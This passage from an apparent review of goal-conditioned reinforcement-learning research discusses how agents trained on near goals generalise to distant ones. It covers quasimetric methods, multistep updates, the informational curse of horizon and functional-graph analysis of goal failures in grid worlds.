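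The tests used one small maze and a few network designs, so the correlation is only suggestive. It does fit the theory, under which a policy that has mastered nearby goals and needs no waypoints should also reach more distant ones.

### Ants beyond ten metres

For the main test, Myers and colleagues enlarged the open-ground ant task from the collection in which PPO with a sparse reward had done poorly. They varied both the start and the goal, keeping the two within 10 metres of each other during training. Each ant trained from scratch for 100 million steps and then attempted goals at a range of distances. Some success carried over to longer trips, depending on the learning algorithm and the network architecture, but no method generalised perfectly.

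They also compared CMD-1 with ordinary contrastive learning on an ant in a winding S-shaped corridor and on a simulated humanoid. Training used goals within 10 metres, and the tests compared success at 5 and 10 metres, at 15 and 30, and at 25 and 50. CMD-1 generalised better in both environments. Only the last two comparisons test generalisation, because 5 and 10 metres both lie within the training range. Also, η is the ratio of the two success rates, so it doesn't show how high they are. An agent that succeeds 2 per cent of the time at 25 metres and 1 per cent at 50 has the same η as one that goes from 80 to 40 per cent.

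Myers and colleagues tested contrastive learning, the off-policy method SAC and CMD-1, but not PPO, so the results don't show whether a PPO ant that had mastered near goals would walk on to far ones. I expect it would do worse than CMD-1 unless its goal input had something like the cap on the humanoid's, because nothing in an ordinary policy network makes it treat a goal and a waypoint alike. None of the agents was pretrained, so any horizon generalisation came from the training goals, the variety of starting places and the form of the network.

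### Longer mazes and a box-moving puzzle

In *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025) reached much greater distances with MQE, a method that learns from a fixed set of recordings instead of collecting its own data. They trained it on recorded ant trips only 4 metres long and tested it in mazes of increasing size. The largest maze, which they built for these tests, takes up to 4,000 steps to cross. Only MQE, of the four methods tested, ever succeeded there.

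One of the three methods that failed also used a quasimetric network, so the triangle inequality was not enough by itself. MQE adds a different way of passing distances along. A standard update compares the current state with the next one, so information about a far goal spreads one step at a time. MQE instead picks a waypoint w some k steps later in the same recording and trains the network towards

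e^(−d((s,a),g)) = γᵏ · e^(−d(w,g))

which means that the distance from here is the distance from w plus a fixed amount for each of the k steps. In a very large humanoid maze this succeeded 26.5 per cent of the time when k varied at random. Success was 1.7 per cent when k was always 50, and zero when it was always 1.

Quasimetric networks don't always help. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) trained agents to carry boxes to target cells on a small grid. Some boxes were already in place during training, but none were in the test, so the agent had to combine familiar steps into a longer task. CMD, the quasimetric method, learned more slowly than plain contrastive learning and had a wider gap between training and test performance. They suggest that the direction-dependent part of the network hinders learning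 when trips take equally long in both directions. That may be right, but an ant on open ground can also walk back about as easily as it came. Much larger networks narrowed the gap between training and test for several methods.

In a second version of the puzzle, the premise about starting states can fail. The agents learned to move boxes from one quarter of the board to a neighbouring quarter, and were tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite one, which they could do in two familiar moves. With one box, a standard method called DQN did this almost perfectly. With four boxes it never succeeded, although it had trained on four. If it carried one box on towards the final quarter before the others had reached the halfway one, the boxes were in an arrangement it had never seen in training, and it had not mastered any short moves from there.

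### When practice on distant goals spoils near ones

Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) found in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* that training on distant goals as well as near ones can damage the near-goal skills that longer trips depend on. Adding distant goals is therefore a risky remedy when training on near goals doesn't generalise well enough.

Zhou and colleagues used recorded data, mostly of a robot arm moving cubes. As is usual, they set the goal for each training example to a later state in the same recording, and they varied how much later it was. An agent trained on distant goals is ordinarily also tested on them, so a failure could come from the harder test rather than the training. To separate these causes, they gave every policy a perfect planner at test time, which supplied a subgoal a fixed, short distance ahead. Each policy therefore had to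 reach only near goals, however distant its training goals had been.

Policies trained by behaviour cloning got much worse as their training goals moved farther away, while those trained with reinforcement-learning objectives declined less. The mix of training goals also mattered. Policies kept much of their performance when training included some distant goals but favoured near ones, and every method did worse when some of the goals were states unrelated to the recording.

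Their explanation is that a distant goal often says little about what to do now. Suppose a robot has to move three cubes and the recordings contain every order equally often. If the goal is the state just after the first cube has moved, it reveals which cube to pick up, which is worth log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits of information. If the goal is the final arrangement, all the orders lead to it and it reveals nothing about which cube comes first. Zhou and colleagues prove that the information a future state gives about the current action can never increase as that state gets farther away, provided the behaviour in the recordings depends only on the current state. Their bound on how much a policy can depend on its goal is

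(average squared distance from a goal-blind policy) ≤ (average of Δ²)/(8α²) + I

where I is this information, Δ is the difference in estimated value between the best and worst actions, and α sets how strongly the policy follows those values. Only reinforcement learning has the first term, which may be why it holds up better. But Δ shrinks with distance as well. With γ = 0.99, a mistake that costs two steps lowers the value by 0.018 when the goal is 10 steps away and by 0.0027 when it is 200 steps away.

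The networks changed as the theory predicts. Zhou and colleagues measured how much a policy's action changed after a small change in its goal or its state. The longer the training horizon, the less the goal mattered, even for near goals. They then trained a separate policy on near goals only and made the full policy copy how that policy's actions respond to changes in state. Adding this to an existing method changed the average success rates as follows:

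| Task | Existing method | With copied responses |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 40% | 57% |
| Three cubes | 4% | 30% |
| 4×4 button puzzle | 26% | 41% |
| Ant, giant maze | 73% | 87% |

The gain for the ant came partly from the near-goal policy's smaller network. When the near-goal policy had the same design as the full policy, the ant succeeded 80 per cent of the time. The extra training also takes longer, nearly four times as long on the humanoid mazes.

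Zhou and colleagues did not test agents that gather their own data, so an ant learning by PPO might not have this problem. Their result still weakens the case for simply adding distant goals to the training set. It is at least consistent with training an agent mainly on near goals and using waypoints to reach distant ones. Pretrained skills made success fall more slowly with distance in a planner that chose short actions in a similar way.

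### Neighbouring goals with opposite outcomes

Success rates grouped by distance can also hide why an agent fails. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) examined every start and goal in small grid worlds. The agents trained for 500 episodes, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Their training starts and goals came from the whole grid, so the study tested learning rather than horizon generalisation. In the main 8×8 grid, success averaged 44 per cent but ranged from 26 to 67 per cent across 20 runs that differed only in random seed.

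Success fell with distance and varied more between runs on longer trips, but distance did not explain which goals failed. With one trained policy, the agent reached cell (3,4) from everywhere on the grid but failed to reach the diagonally adjacent cell (4,3) from most starting positions.

Dash explains such cases by drawing an arrow from each cell to the cell the policy would move to next. For example, in a corridor of six cells with the goal in cell 6, a policy might step right from every cell except cell 3, where it steps left. An agent that starts in cell 4 or 5 reaches the goal, but one that starts in cell 1, 2 or 3 moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever. The distant starts fail because of one wrong arrow, and correcting it would let every start succeed.

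Dash drew such maps for 7,760 combinations of trained policy and goal, across the 8×8 grid, a 12×12 grid and a grid with a narrow passage:

| What the arrows look like | Share of maps | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Most cells lead to the goal | 17.4% | 94% |
| One loop or dead end captures most cells | 54.1% | 7% |
| Several loops or dead ends share the cells | 24.5% | 24% |
| Mixed | 4.0% | 55% |

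A simple check near the goal predicted most failures, meaning goals with under 25 per cent success. Dash counted the share of the goal's neighbouring cells from which the policy steps straight into the goal, and predicted failure whenever that share was one half or less. In the main setting, 92 per cent of the goals the check flagged were failures, and it caught 93 per cent of all failures. No agent can arrive from outside when the share is zero, but only 17 per cent of the failures had a share of zero, so most of this accuracy does not follow from the definition. The check misses cases like the corridor, where the last step is right and an earlier one is wrong.

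Dash gave extra practice on hard goals by sampling cells at the edge of the grid about three times as often as interior ones. This raised success on edge goals from 31 to 34 per cent but lowered it on interior goals from 40 to 37 per cent.

The grids are tiny and the training is short, so an ant with a well-trained gait may not fail in the same way. If it does, an η of 0.5 could mean either that the ant gets lost on half of its trips to every far goal, or that it always reaches half of the far goals and never reaches the rest. More practice on short trips from the places where the ant turns the wrong way could fix the second problem, but an average over distance doesn't show where those places are.
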